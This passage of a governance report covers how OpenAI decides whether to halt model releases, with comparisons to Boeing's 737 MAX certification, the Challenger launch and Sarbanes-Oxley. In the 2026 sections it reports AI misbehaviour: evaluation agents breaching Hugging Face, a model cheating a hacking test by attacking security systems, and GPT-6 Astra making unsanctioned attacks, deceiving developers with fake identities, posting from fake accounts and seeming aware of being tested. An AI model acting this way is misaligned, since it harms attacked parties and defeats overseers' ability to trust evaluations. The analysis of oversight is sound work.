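The directors had the legal right to hold out, and neither the staff nor the investors could outvote them. But if they had held out, they would have controlled a company with hardly any staff, while Altman's team carried on at Microsoft, which already held a licence to much of OpenAI's technology. The power to remove the chief executive did not let the directors stop the work he led, because the staff were free to continue it at another company, where the directors had no authority.

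The crisis was not a clean test of a safety veto, because the directors were not blocking a particular model and gave no detailed public reason for the dismissal. WilmerHale, a law firm hired by OpenAI to review the events, concluded in March 2024 that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not from concerns about product safety. If the directors had been able to point to a failed safety test, more of the staff might have supported them.

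Toner said in May 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes, and that the directors had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter. Taylor responded by citing the law firm's review. If Toner is right, the board was short of leverage and also lacked information it would need to stop a release, including notice that one was coming.

### The Safety and Security Committee

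OpenAI created a Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, with Altman as one of its members. He left it that September, when OpenAI recast it as an independent committee of the board. It then had four members:

- Zico Kolter, the chair, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University
- Adam D'Angelo
- Paul Nakasone, a retired general who had led the US National Security Agency
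- Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony

Company executives brief the committee on the safety evaluations of major models. Together with the full board, the committee can delay a release until the executives have addressed its concerns. The committee was independent of the executives, but all four members also sat on the main board, so it was not independent of the directors responsible for the whole company.

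In October 2025 OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The nonprofit kept control. OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the change, since both supervise charities. They obtained several commitments about safety:

- The committee remains part of the nonprofit and can require safety measures, up to halting a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
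- Its chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not on the company's, whose meetings he may attend as an observer.
- On questions of safety and security, the company's directors may consider only its mission and not the financial interests of shareholders.
- The attorneys general receive advance notice of significant changes in governance.

These commitments are harder to withdraw than Anthropic's scaling policy, because OpenAI made them to public officials and cannot cancel them by publishing a new version. Under the rule about the company's directors, a director also can't use the fear of being accused of neglecting shareholders as an excuse for voting against an expensive delay.

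The overlap between the boards remains a weakness. When the new structure took effect, Altman and every other nonprofit director except Kolter also sat on the company's board. Most of the people who control the committee's membership therefore also oversee the company's sales and fundraising. The committee also has no way to counter the threat that defeated the board in 2023, because staff could still threaten to leave if it halted a model that most of them wanted to release.

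### Who decides under the Preparedness Framework

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out how the company handles models that could contribute to severe harm, meaning thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic losses. It covers biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. In each area, a "High" model would significantly increase an existing danger and needs adequate safeguards before release. A "Critical" model would create an unprecedented danger and needs safeguards during development as well.

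An internal panel, the Safety Advisory Group, reads a report on what a model can do and judges whether the model has crossed a threshold. If it has, the group reads a second report on the safeguards and recommends whether to release the model, test further or add protections. The chief executive, or someone he designates, receives the recommendation and makes the final decision.

| Who | Who appoints them | Power over a release |
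|---|---|---|
| Safety Advisory Group | OpenAI's leadership, for one-year terms | Recommends |
| Chief executive or his delegate | The board appoints the chief executive, who chooses any delegate | Decides |
| Safety and Security Committee | The nonprofit's board | Reviews the decision and can require a halt |

The advisory group cannot delay a decision by withholding its advice. OpenAI states that leadership can decide without the group, which "does not have the ability to 'filibuster'". Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer has more formal power, since he and the chief executive decide together. However, OpenAI documents its reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, so a chief executive who overruled the group would have to expect colleagues to find out.

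If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, the framework also allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements in that area. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and share information to support that claim.

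This is a marginal risk argument with conditions. Suppose that five developers all have safeguards worth 8 out of 10 and one of them drops to 4. If the other four had OpenAI's clause, each could drop to just above 4 and still be more careful than the fifth, which would have set the standard for all of them. The condition about overall risk might prevent this, but each of the four could truthfully argue that its own change added little risk.

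Anthropic requires its board and its trust to approve a Risk Report that relies heavily on such an argument. OpenAI has no equivalent vote and depends more on publicity. Rivals' models can also affect an OpenAI release without an announcement, because the advisory group considers the risk they already pose whenever it judges whether safeguards are sufficient.

According to Fortune (2025), OpenAI had previously said it would not release any model above "medium" risk. Fortune reported that the new version divided safety and security experts, several of whom commended the company for publishing it voluntarily.

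### The promise of a fifth of its computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had never supplied that share and had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips. Sutskever and Jan Leike, who co-led the team, resigned that month. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get computing power. OpenAI then dissolved the team.

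OpenAI promised the team a fifth of the computing power the company had in mid-2023, so if its total later grew tenfold, the team's share would be only 2%. OpenAI published no schedule and no running count of the chips the team used, so outsiders learned of the shortfall only because insiders talked. Breaking the promise caused OpenAI some embarrassment and led two well-known researchers to leave, but it carried no financial penalty.

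### The first "Critical" model

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 is better evidence that it will accept delays. That summer, agents running one of its cybersecurity evaluations broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company then paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks to improve security. It continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls and did not restart a large training run until 28 August.

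OpenAI had another reason for caution. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in early August the company said it could not rule out that its next model, Astra, had Critical cyber capabilities. Later that month OpenAI announced that it was pausing some work. Anthropic had just insisted that its own safety measures were good enough for it not to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public. OpenAI held back even though its closest rival had said it would not slow down, which the simple game between two developers would not predict.

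The new monitoring safeguards also added about 20% in computing overhead, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

The Preparedness Framework contributed less to the delay than one might expect. Its 2025 version requires OpenAI to halt development of a model with Critical cyber capabilities until the company has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard. On 18 August OpenAI was still rewriting the framework. To its credit, it had acted for weeks as though the threshold might apply. But when it formally declared Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, it judged the safeguards sufficient for release in the same announcement, so the declaration required no further delay.

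Accounts also conflict over who was doing the checking. The Financial Times reported in August that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team in July. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed.

OpenAI called Astra "our most aligned model to date" when it announced the model's safeguards. It had built a test that gave a model very hard hacking tasks, on which the model could cheat by attacking the surrounding security systems. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat this way in 56% of the tests, and Astra in none. OpenAI released Astra as GPT-6 Astra in early September.

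Four weeks after the announcement, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that, in its simulations, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. It created fake identities to deceive developers and posted comments from fake accounts disputing accurate security reviews. The model often seemed aware that it was in a simulation, which makes the result harder to interpret. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, quotes the institute's Robert Kirk, who still found the result concerning because the model also attacked targets it had stated were real.

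OpenAI and the institute ran different tests, so both sets of results may be accurate. OpenAI may also have believed everything in its announcement. But a score of zero on a test that OpenAI designed around one incident was weak evidence for a general claim about the model's alignment.

### The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release an improved version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October, but confirmed on 28 September, the day the institute's findings came out, that it would not. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). According to Kanchwala (2026, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*), it had done worse than its predecessor in one evaluation of whether it stayed within its authorised scope and another of whether it accurately reported what it had done.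 The model had also become more persistent in completing tasks, and *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes OpenAI as weighing this persistence against unauthorised behaviour.

Jain explained the decision, but press reports attribute it to OpenAI rather than to a named person. Under the framework, the decision was up to Altman or his delegate. Jackson calls it "seemingly unilateral" and does not mention the Safety and Security Committee. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI's executives will sometimes act on a bad test result, but not that the committee can make them do so.

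OpenAI announced the decision at a bad time for the company, the day before DevDay, its annual event for software developers, and some users said they would switch to Anthropic's models. Jackson expected some people to dismiss the announcement as a publicity stunt, but pointed to signs that investors were reacting badly to talk of unsafe models. The announcement also went against OpenAI's interest in looking careful and competent, so it is easier to believe than praise for its own model would be.

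Other circumstances limited OpenAI's losses. GPT-6 Astra was less than a month old and still on sale, and OpenAI had released two more models, Sol and Luna, the week before, according to Gangwar (2026), in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. The company also said it would build later versions on the same base model, so it kept most of its investment. The replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in mid-November, about seven weeks after the announcement and two to six weeks later than the planned October release. By 17 November it ranked second in the world, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index*.

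Outsiders cannot easily check whether GPT-6.2 Astra met the standard that its predecessor failed. The 2025 framework refers to "sufficiently minimal indications" of deception without setting a numerical limit, and OpenAI decides what is sufficient. Outsiders also cannot tell from one cancelled release how often OpenAI approves unfit models. The cancellation shows that OpenAI does not approve all of them, but to estimate the share, an outsider would need to know how many other models did badly in testing and were released anyway.

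OpenAI has since proposed stricter practices. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on the day of the cancellation, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any advanced training run that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks. It describes full safety cases, the evidence-based arguments used in aviation and nuclear power, as an aspiration.

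David Robinson, who had led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports, had resigned by early October, calling the company's culture "broken". OpenAI replied that it was strengthening its controls and slowed down when necessary, according to Digital Market Reports' *OpenAI Safety Report Leader Resigns* (2026). Robinson's criticism carries weight because few people were better placed to compare what the company published with what happened inside it, and because he gave up an influential job. A broken culture would not by itself make the reports false, but their accuracy would depend on individuals such as Robinson, who had left. OpenAI's reply is partly true, since it had shelved a model days earlier, but a company can slow down for one release and still have the problem he described.

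### OpenAI beside other developers

Most developers promise less than OpenAI and Anthropic do about who can stop a release. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) compared the published frameworks of 12 companies with practices from industries such as aviation, nuclear power and finance. They scored each framework on 65 criteria, recorded the passages that supported each score, and combined the scores into a weighted average. Board oversight is one of six parts of the governance score, along with decision-making, advice and challenge, audit, risk culture and transparency.

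The percentages measure how much of the recommended practice a company has committed to in writing. They do not measure how safe its models are or how likely its board is to block an unsafe one. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median governance score was 20%.

Stelling and colleagues also calculated a "peer ceiling", the score of an imaginary company that copied the best performer on every criterion. If one company scored 75% and 0% on two equally weighted criteria and another scored 0% and 50%, their averages would be 37.5% and 25%, but the peer ceiling would be 62.5%. For governance, the peer ceiling was 75%, 55 percentage points above the median and the widest gap in any area. Developers could therefore greatly improve their governance by adopting promises a competitor has already made.

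Anthropic scored 75% on whether it has an executive dedicated to risk, three companies scored 25%, and the other eight, including OpenAI, scored zero. OpenAI scored zero because its framework describes no executive with that role, although Jain runs a department responsible for safety.

A study of documents can credit a company for having a committee with the power to halt a release, but it cannot measure whether the committee would prevail if the staff opposed it. OpenAI's board had ample written powers when it fired Sam Altman in November 2023, yet he returned as CEO within days after most employees threatened to quit.

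A California law, SB 53, gives the written promises some legal force. Large developers must publish a framework and can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, although Stelling and colleagues note that what counts as a violation is still unclear. In the earlier example, a false attestation was worth $10 billion and had a 20% chance of exposure, so keeping the developer honest required a loss of more than $50 billion, which is over 50,000 times the maximum fine for a single violation.

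## Engineers who sign off for their employer: Boeing's delegated certification

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve the design of every new airliner before it can carry passengers. The agency lets the manufacturer's employees do most of the checking, so a Boeing engineer may certify on the government's behalf that a Boeing system meets the rules. Boeing engineers did this for the 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. Unlike Anthropic's safety officer, who signs only for the company, these engineers also represented a regulator that could ground the fleet, so one might have expected them to find it easier to refuse to sign.

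### How delegation works

Under its Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) system, the FAA authorises a company to perform certain certification tasks through a unit of the company's own employees. At the time of the MAX, these employees were called authorized representatives. A representative studies a design or a test result and decides whether it complies with a particular regulation. A representative who is not satisfied can withhold a finding of compliance, and the company must then change the design, supply better evidence or take the matter to the FAA.

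Much of what outsiders know about how this worked at Boeing comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation. Under an older system, the FAA chose individual engineers and dealt with them directly, although many worked for manufacturers. Organization Designation Authorization (ODA), which the FAA introduced in 2005 and fully implemented in 2009, allowed experienced companies to choose the engineers themselves with little FAA involvement. Boeing chose about 1,500, and it also paid them, supervised them and decided whether to promote them. Boeing managers and advisers stood between these engineers and the FAA's experts, which saved the experts time but made it harder for an engineer to mention a doubt informally.

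The FAA still issues the design certificate, and it can reserve any finding for its own staff. Under the federal regulations in the eCFR, representatives may not issue an approval until the FAA has made those findings. According to Adams and Reese's *Organization Designation Authorization*, a law firm's overview, the FAA can end a company's authorisation whenever it likes, and the company's senior managers must sign a memorandum accepting their obligations.

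The FAA's power to end an authorisation is weaker than it looks. In 2020 the Transportation Department's inspector general counted 42 people in the FAA office that oversaw Boeing. Only 23 were engineers, or one for about every 65 representatives. The agency did not have the staff to take over Boeing's certification work, so withdrawing the company's whole authorisation would have stopped most of that work, as Boeing's managers presumably knew.

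### What the engineers knew about MCAS

The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted in a different position, which made the aircraft less stable in some conditions. Boeing compensated with software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved the horizontal stabiliser on the tail to push the nose down. MCAS relied on one of two sensors that measure the aircraft's angle to the oncoming air. If that sensor wrongly showed the nose too high, MCAS pushed the nose down, and could do so again after the pilots pulled it back up. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018 and four times on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019.

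In 2013 the FAA delegated 28 of the MAX's 87 certification tasks to Boeing, about a third. By November 2016, four months before the FAA approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91, or 87%. A panel of US and foreign aviation authorities later found that the FAA had at first kept the safety documents for MCAS, then delegated them to Boeing too.

Boeing's representatives knew several things about MCAS, and about a related cockpit alert, that they did not pass on.

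| When | What one or more representatives knew | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | Boeing staff planned to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to an existing system, because calling it new might mean more certification work and pilot training | A representative agreed to the plan |
| 2015 | MCAS might be vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor | A representative raised the question, but Boeing delivered the aircraft with that design |
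| 2015–2018 | In a 2012 simulator test, a Boeing pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to MCAS and considered the result catastrophic; federal guidance assumed a response within four seconds | At least four representatives knew of the test |
| 2016 | A test pilot had trouble with the aircraft when MCAS activated repeatedly | A representative raised the problem; Boeing found no real violation of a requirement and made minor adjustments |
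| 2017 | An alert that warned pilots when the two sensors disagreed did not work on most MAX aircraft | Boeing went on delivering them |

The House committee found no evidence that the representatives told the FAA about any of this. Boeing disputed the committee's account of the 2013 meeting, saying its staff had merely agreed to keep using the name MCAS. But the meeting record shows that they planned to use the name internally and describe the software externally as part of the older system.

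Not all of these silences broke a rule. The representatives had to judge whether the design complied with the regulations, and they had no general duty to pass on their worries. At least one objected inside Boeing, but that had little effect on the design.

The most damaging gap in the FAA's knowledge began in March 2016, when Boeing managers approved a redesign that gave MCAS more power to move the stabiliser at low speed. Within hours, Boeing asked the FAA to let it remove references to MCAS from the flight crew manual, and the FAA agreed. Neither the officials who agreed nor the office that oversaw Boeing knew about the redesign, although FAA test pilots in another office did. The committee could not establish whether Boeing had coordinated the redesign's approval with its request to the FAA.

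The Transportation Department's Office of Inspector General published an audit of the certification in February 2021. The auditors found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the established process, but that the FAA had not fully understood Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS (AVweb, *OIG 737 MAX Audit Finds FAA Process Issues*). They also concluded that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its representatives were independent enough (Fierce Sensors, *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight*).

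An engineer who signs that a system meets a standard vouches only for what the standard covers, so an aircraft can pass the required checks and still be unfit to fly. An AI developer's attestation has the same limit, and standards for AI are much less mature than those for airliners.

### Schedule pressure and Airbus

Airbus, Boeing's main rival, launched the A320neo in December 2010 and promised airlines up to 15% better fuel efficiency. The next month, the head of Boeing's airliner business told staff he did not expect to put new engines on the 737 and would probably develop a new aircraft instead. That spring American Airlines, which had bought only from Boeing for more than a decade, warned Boeing that it was about to order hundreds of aircraft from Airbus. By August Boeing had announced a 737 with new engines. One analyst estimated that this would cost about $3 billion, compared with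 about $10 billion for a new design.

Boeing then had a reason to present every change as small. If the MAX was similar enough to earlier models, the FAA could certify it as an amendment to a design first approved in 1967, and airlines could avoid training their pilots in simulators. Managers rejected an engineer's proposal for an additional airspeed indicator, partly because of its cost and partly because it might have required simulator training. They also cut 2,000 hours from testing of the aircraft's electronics. Senior managers kept a countdown clock in their conference room, and the chief project engineer received restricted stock options as thanks for keeping to the schedule.

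Dennis Muilenburg, then Boeing's chief executive, told Congress in 2019 that competitive pressure never took priority over safety. The committee's evidence contradicts him, but it does not imply that anyone knowingly built a dangerous aircraft. Each decision saved some time or money, and each probably seemed defensible to people who wanted to stay on schedule.

### Surveys of undue pressure

In November 2016, while the FAA was still certifying the MAX, Boeing surveyed the members of its ODA unit. Of the more than 520 who responded, 39%, or about 200 people, said they had perceived undue pressure, and 80% of that group had perceived it more than once. Of all respondents, 29% were worried about the consequences of reporting it. Respondents blamed the pressure on heavy workloads, tight schedules and the confusion of serving both Boeing and the FAA. The House committee got the results from a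 whistleblower.

The survey measured perceptions, and people who had felt pressure may have been more likely to respond. But even if nobody else in the unit had felt any, the 200 who reported it would be about 13% of the 1,500 representatives. Muilenburg emphasized that 97% understood how to report undue pressure. That is compatible with the other results, since an engineer can know how to report pressure and still expect to suffer for doing so.

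FAA staff also reported pressure. Between October 2019 and February 2020, the nonprofit MITRE surveyed the 7,147 people in the agency's aviation safety organisation, and 1,814 replied. Among respondents in aircraft certification, 56% thought external pressure got in the way of safety decisions, and 54% thought the FAA did not delegate appropriately. Among all respondents, 69% were comfortable reporting safety issues, but 49% believed nobody would address them. Only a quarter of the staff replied, so these percentages may not represent everyone.

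Moving a decision from the company to the regulator does not necessarily free it from commercial pressure. The House committee also described cases in which FAA managers sided with Boeing against the agency's own experts, including disputes over the MAX's rudder cables and the 787's lightning protection. The Senate Commerce Committee found that Boeing had improperly influenced the FAA's simulator tests of pilots' reaction times while the agency was deciding whether the MAX could fly again.

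### The reforms of 2020 and what followed

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. One provision, in the U.S. Code's *Approval of organization designation authorization unit members*, requires the FAA to approve each person a company has selected for its unit since 1 January 2022. Other provisions prohibit supervisors at makers of large airliners from interfering with unit members, for instance by threatening them, and bar companies from forbidding members to talk to the FAA.

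The act also bars the FAA from delegating findings about a critical design feature until it has checked the manufacturer's assumptions about how pilots will behave. If this rule had applied to MCAS, FAA staff would have had to examine the assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds.

| | Individual engineers under the older system | Boeing's representatives during the MAX's certification | Unit members since 2022 |
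|---|---|---|---|
| Who selects them | The FAA | Boeing | Boeing, with the FAA's approval |
| Who pays them | Their employer or clients | Boeing | Boeing |
| Contact with the FAA | Regular and direct | Largely through Boeing managers and advisers | The company may not forbid direct contact |

The act also led to a review of Boeing's safety culture. According to the FAA's *Organization Designation Authorization (ODA) Office*, the agency appointed the expert panel in January 2023, with members from NASA, labour unions, airlines and other manufacturers, among others, and the panel published its report on 26 February 2024. The panel found a disconnect between senior management and other employees over safety culture. It also found that Boeing had reorganised the unit, which gave managers fewer opportunities to interfere or retaliate, but that managers could still retaliate through unit members'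 salaries and their ranking for furloughs. It is much harder to prove that a disappointing pay rise was a punishment than to prove that a manager threatened an engineer.

Events soon confirmed that the pressure had continued. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fines of $3,139,319 for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. In one, a Boeing employee outside the unit pressed a member to sign off a 737 MAX that did not comply with the applicable standards, so that the company could meet its delivery schedule. Boeing paid the full amount in January 2026, but the public learned of the payment only through a later Reuters report, according to AVweb's *Boeing’s $3.1 Million FAA Fine Payment Went Undisclosed*.

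The FAA had penalised Boeing for similar conduct before. In a 2015 settlement covering 13 investigations, Boeing agreed to pay $12 million and accepted that the two people in charge of its ODA unit would not advocate for the company. In 2020 the FAA proposed a further penalty of about $1.07 million. It alleged that some unit members had reported to unapproved managers between November 2017 and July 2019, and that managers outside the unit had exerted undue pressure between September 2018 and May 2019, a period that includes both crashes.

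These sums are unlikely to deter a company of Boeing's size. The $3.1 million fine was the maximum the law allowed, but only about a thousandth of the estimated cost of developing the MAX. The loss of delegated powers was a more serious penalty, because it let the FAA control when Boeing could deliver aircraft.

The FAA took over the final safety checks on new 737 MAX aircraft in 2019 and on new 787s in 2022. From September 2025, the FAA and Boeing did the checks in alternating weeks. Their findings were similar, so the agency let Boeing resume responsibility for the checks on all these aircraft in July 2026 (Funk, 2026, *FAA says Boeing can resume self-certifying its jets as airworthy*).

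Taking turns was a sensible test, because the FAA could compare the findings of Boeing's staff with those of its own inspectors on similar aircraft. But Boeing's staff knew they were being tested and may have been unusually careful. The checks also assess whether each finished aircraft is fit for delivery, whereas MCAS was a flaw in the design. Good results are therefore weak evidence that Boeing's engineers would stop a design with a similar flaw.

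### The Challenger launch

Morton Thiokol made the solid rocket boosters for the space shuttle. On 27 January 1986, the evening before Challenger was due to fly, the company's engineers warned NASA by telephone that cold weather could stiffen the rubber O-rings that sealed the boosters' joints, letting hot gas escape. On the coldest previous flight, the O-rings had been at 53°F (12°C), and gas had leaked past some of them. The forecast was far colder. The engineers recommended against launching below 53°F, and Robert Lund, Morton Thiokol's vice president for engineering, presented their recommendation.

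NASA's managers challenged it strongly, and Thiokol asked for a few minutes to talk privately. Two engineers, Roger Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson, argued again for a delay. Four executives then made the decision without them. The most senior, Jerald Mason, told Lund to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat, and Lund changed his position. Allan McDonald, Thiokol's senior representative at the launch site, refused to sign the new recommendation. Joe Kilminster, another vice president, signed it instead. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, and all seven people aboard died.

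The presidential commission that investigated the accident concluded that Thiokol's management had reversed its position, against its engineers' views, to accommodate a major customer. Boisjoly testified that engineers normally had to show that a launch was safe, but that night NASA seemed to expect them to prove that it was not. Their evidence of danger would have been enough to delay the flight under the usual rule, but it did not prove that the launch was unsafe.

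### The case for delegation

The FAA has delegated certification work for more than 50 years, and aviation authorities in other countries also delegate it. The manufacturer's engineers know the product best, and regulators could not easily hire enough people to replace them. In 2018 four US manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft. Without delegation, the FAA would have had to handle roughly 17 times as many activities, although some are much larger than others. The agency also considers it more efficient to manage organisations than many individual engineers, according to NATA's *FAA Updates ODA Procedures for Part 135* (2025), a notice from an aviation trade association.

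Whatever its flaws, delegation has not made flying dangerous in general. Between 2010 and 2018, US airlines operated more than 10 million flights a year, and only one passenger died in an accident.

That record is better evidence for delegation in general than for Boeing's form of it. Many of the aircraft in service during those years dated from before ODA, when the FAA chose the engineers itself. The figures also exclude the MAX crashes, which involved foreign airlines. Boeing developed both the MAX and the 787 under ODA, and regulators grounded both over safety problems. However, the House committee did not attribute all of those problems to delegation, and it did not examine other manufacturers' units.

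The argument from expertise is at least as strong for AI, since developers know far more about their models than any government does. It supports letting a developer's engineers do the checking, but it does not justify letting the developer choose those engineers, set their pay and control what they tell the regulator.

### What made refusal possible

McDonald could refuse to sign, but he could not stop the launch because NASA accepted another executive's signature. Such a veto works only if the company cannot turn to someone more willing. Boeing's representatives could also refuse, by withholding a finding of compliance, but this did not help when they were worried about something that broke no clear requirement. In those cases, they needed a way to tell the FAA directly and a reason to think that doing so would not harm their careers.

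The older system gave engineers a selfish reason to refuse to sign off. A former Boeing engineer who had worked under both systems told the *Seattle Times* that under the older one "we knew we'd lose our livelihood" if they didn't decide as the FAA would. The threat may have been weaker than this suggests, since the FAA seldom removed anyone and in one case took more than three years to do so. But because the threat came from the regulator, it offset some of the employer's influence.

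The 2020 act restored part of that arrangement by giving the FAA a say in who joins the unit. But it left Boeing in control of pay and promotion, and the expert panel found that retaliation was still possible there. An AI developer could go further by letting an outside body decide who signs and how much that person is paid, and by agreeing that nobody else's signature would count. Anthropic has not done this for its safety officer.

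## Executives who sign under legal penalty: the Sarbanes-Oxley certifications

When Allan McDonald refused to sign for the Challenger launch, Morton Thiokol found another executive who would. Publicly traded US companies cannot choose who signs for their accounts in this way, because the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 requires the chief executive and the chief financial officer each to certify every annual and quarterly report. Both face personal penalties if the certification is false. Congress passed the act after accounting frauds at Enron, WorldCom and other large companies.

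### What the two officers certify

The act contains two separate certifications. They overlap in content but differ in how much a prosecutor or regulator must prove.

| | Section 302 | Section 906 |
|---|---|---|
| What the officers certify | They have read the report. To their knowledge, it contains no materially untrue or misleading statement, and the accounts fairly present the company's finances. They have evaluated the company's internal controls and told its auditors about serious weaknesses and any fraud by managers. | The report complies with securities law and fairly presents the company's finances. |
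| State of mind needed for liability | Carelessness is enough | The officer must know that the certification is false |
| Penalty | Civil penalties, and possibly a ban on running a public company | Up to $1 million and 10 years in prison, or $5 million and 20 years if the false certification is "willful" |

A misstatement is material if a reasonable investor would consider it important. In *Unflexed Muscle*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post summarising their 2025 study of enforcement, Marc Steinberg and A.B. Steinberg read section 302 as covering negligence. Lacey, George and Stoltenberg (2005), in *Assessing the Deterrent Effect of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's Certification Provisions*, stress how far the act moved responsibility from the company to the individual. A 1977 law, passed after a bribery scandal, had required companies to keep accurate books but had not made chief executives vouch for them.

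No chief executive can personally check the accounts of a hundred subsidiaries. Many companies therefore ask division heads and accountants to sign internal "sub-certifications" before the two officers sign the public certification. A manager who knows about a fake sale must then either report it or lie in writing. But clean sub-certifications also help the chief executive argue later that nobody mentioned a problem.

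### The natural experiment of 2002

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US share markets, required certification from large companies before Congress extended the requirement to all listed ones. On 27 June 2002 it ordered the chief executives and finance chiefs of 947 companies, each with annual revenue above $1.2 billion, to swear that their latest accounts were accurate or explain under oath why they could not. Most of the companies had until 14 August, and more than nine in ten of these companies certified in time.

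Economists could then test whether investors valued the signatures. They used abnormal returns, the part of a share's price movement that the wider market does not explain. If a share normally moves in line with the market and rises 1.5% on a day when the market rises 1%, its abnormal return is 0.5%.

Utpal Bhattacharya, Peter Groznik and Bruce Haslem examined 688 companies with the August deadline. They found no significant abnormal returns for companies that certified or for those that did not, and no significant change in trading volume or volatility. Hirtle (2003) reports in *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* that every company that failed to certify was already in bankruptcy proceedings or well-publicised accounting trouble. Haslem explained that "the market had already sorted out which were good or bad" (quoted in Yeager, *FSU researcher*).

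Investors also expected almost every company to certify, so even an informative certification might have moved prices very little. Suppose a company's shares are worth $100 if its executives can certify and $80 if they cannot, and investors put the chance of certification at 95%. The shares trade at $99 beforehand, so certification raises them by only about 1%. A surprise refusal would cut them by 19%, but investors already distrusted the companies that refused in 2002.

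Hirtle studied only banks and did find a gain. All 40 bank holding companies in the sample certified. The first two did so on 31 July, and their shares had abnormal returns of 2.2% to 2.45%. Shares in the banks that had not yet certified also rose that day, by an average of 0.45% to 0.75%, perhaps because investors expected them to certify too. Hirtle added each bank's return on 31 July to its return on its own certification day and estimated a total gain of 0.85% to 1%.

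The result depends on that addition, since the average gain on the certification days alone was only 0.2% to 0.3% and not statistically significant. But shares in the 25 next-largest banks, which the order did not cover, showed no significant gain on the same dates. If good news for banks in general had caused the rise, those shares should have risen too.

Hirtle's explanation is that banks are opaque, because outsiders find it hard to value their loans and a bank can change its trading positions quickly. Gains tended to be larger at banks with more hard-to-judge assets and at those on which credit rating agencies disagreed. AI developers' systems are also hard for outsiders to judge, which would seem to favour certification, but the developers have no examiner comparable to the Federal Reserve. Its staff reviewed the banks' quarterly reports and spot-checked the figures behind them, so a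 bank's chief executive who signed false accounts ran a real risk of discovery.

Griffin (2003), working with David Lont, measured how far share prices moved regardless of direction, because if half the shares rise by 2% and half fall by 2%, the average return is zero even though investors have reacted. They compared price movements at 645 companies in the summer of 2002 with movements at the same companies in earlier years. Prices moved unusually far around the SEC's order, the passage of the act, and the SEC's proposal to extend certification to every listed company. They also moved more than usual around certifications filed on 14 August, but not around those filed on other days.

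Griffin and Lont criticise Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem for ignoring earnings announcements that fell on some of the same dates. They also object that the earlier study included the days around certification in its measure of normal volatility, which made a reaction harder to detect.

The reaction does not show that investors were reassured, though. In a letter to the SEC, Griffin wrote that investors seemed uncertain, and possibly confused, about what certification and the rest of the act would cost. WorldCom had disclosed its $3.8 billion accounting fraud on 25 June, two days before the order. Griffin and Lont subtracted overall market movements, but a scandal of that size could have affected individual shares in ways their method would not remove.

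The three findings are compatible. Across all large companies, the average share did not gain from certification. Banks' shares may have gained because investors could see less of what banks owned than of what other companies owned. The new rules also made many companies' share prices rise and fall more sharply.

### Whether misreporting fell

Share prices in 2002 could not show whether executives would report more honestly afterwards. In *SOX after Ten Years* (2014), John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies and concluded that financial reporting appeared to have improved since the act, but found only weak evidence that the act was the cause.

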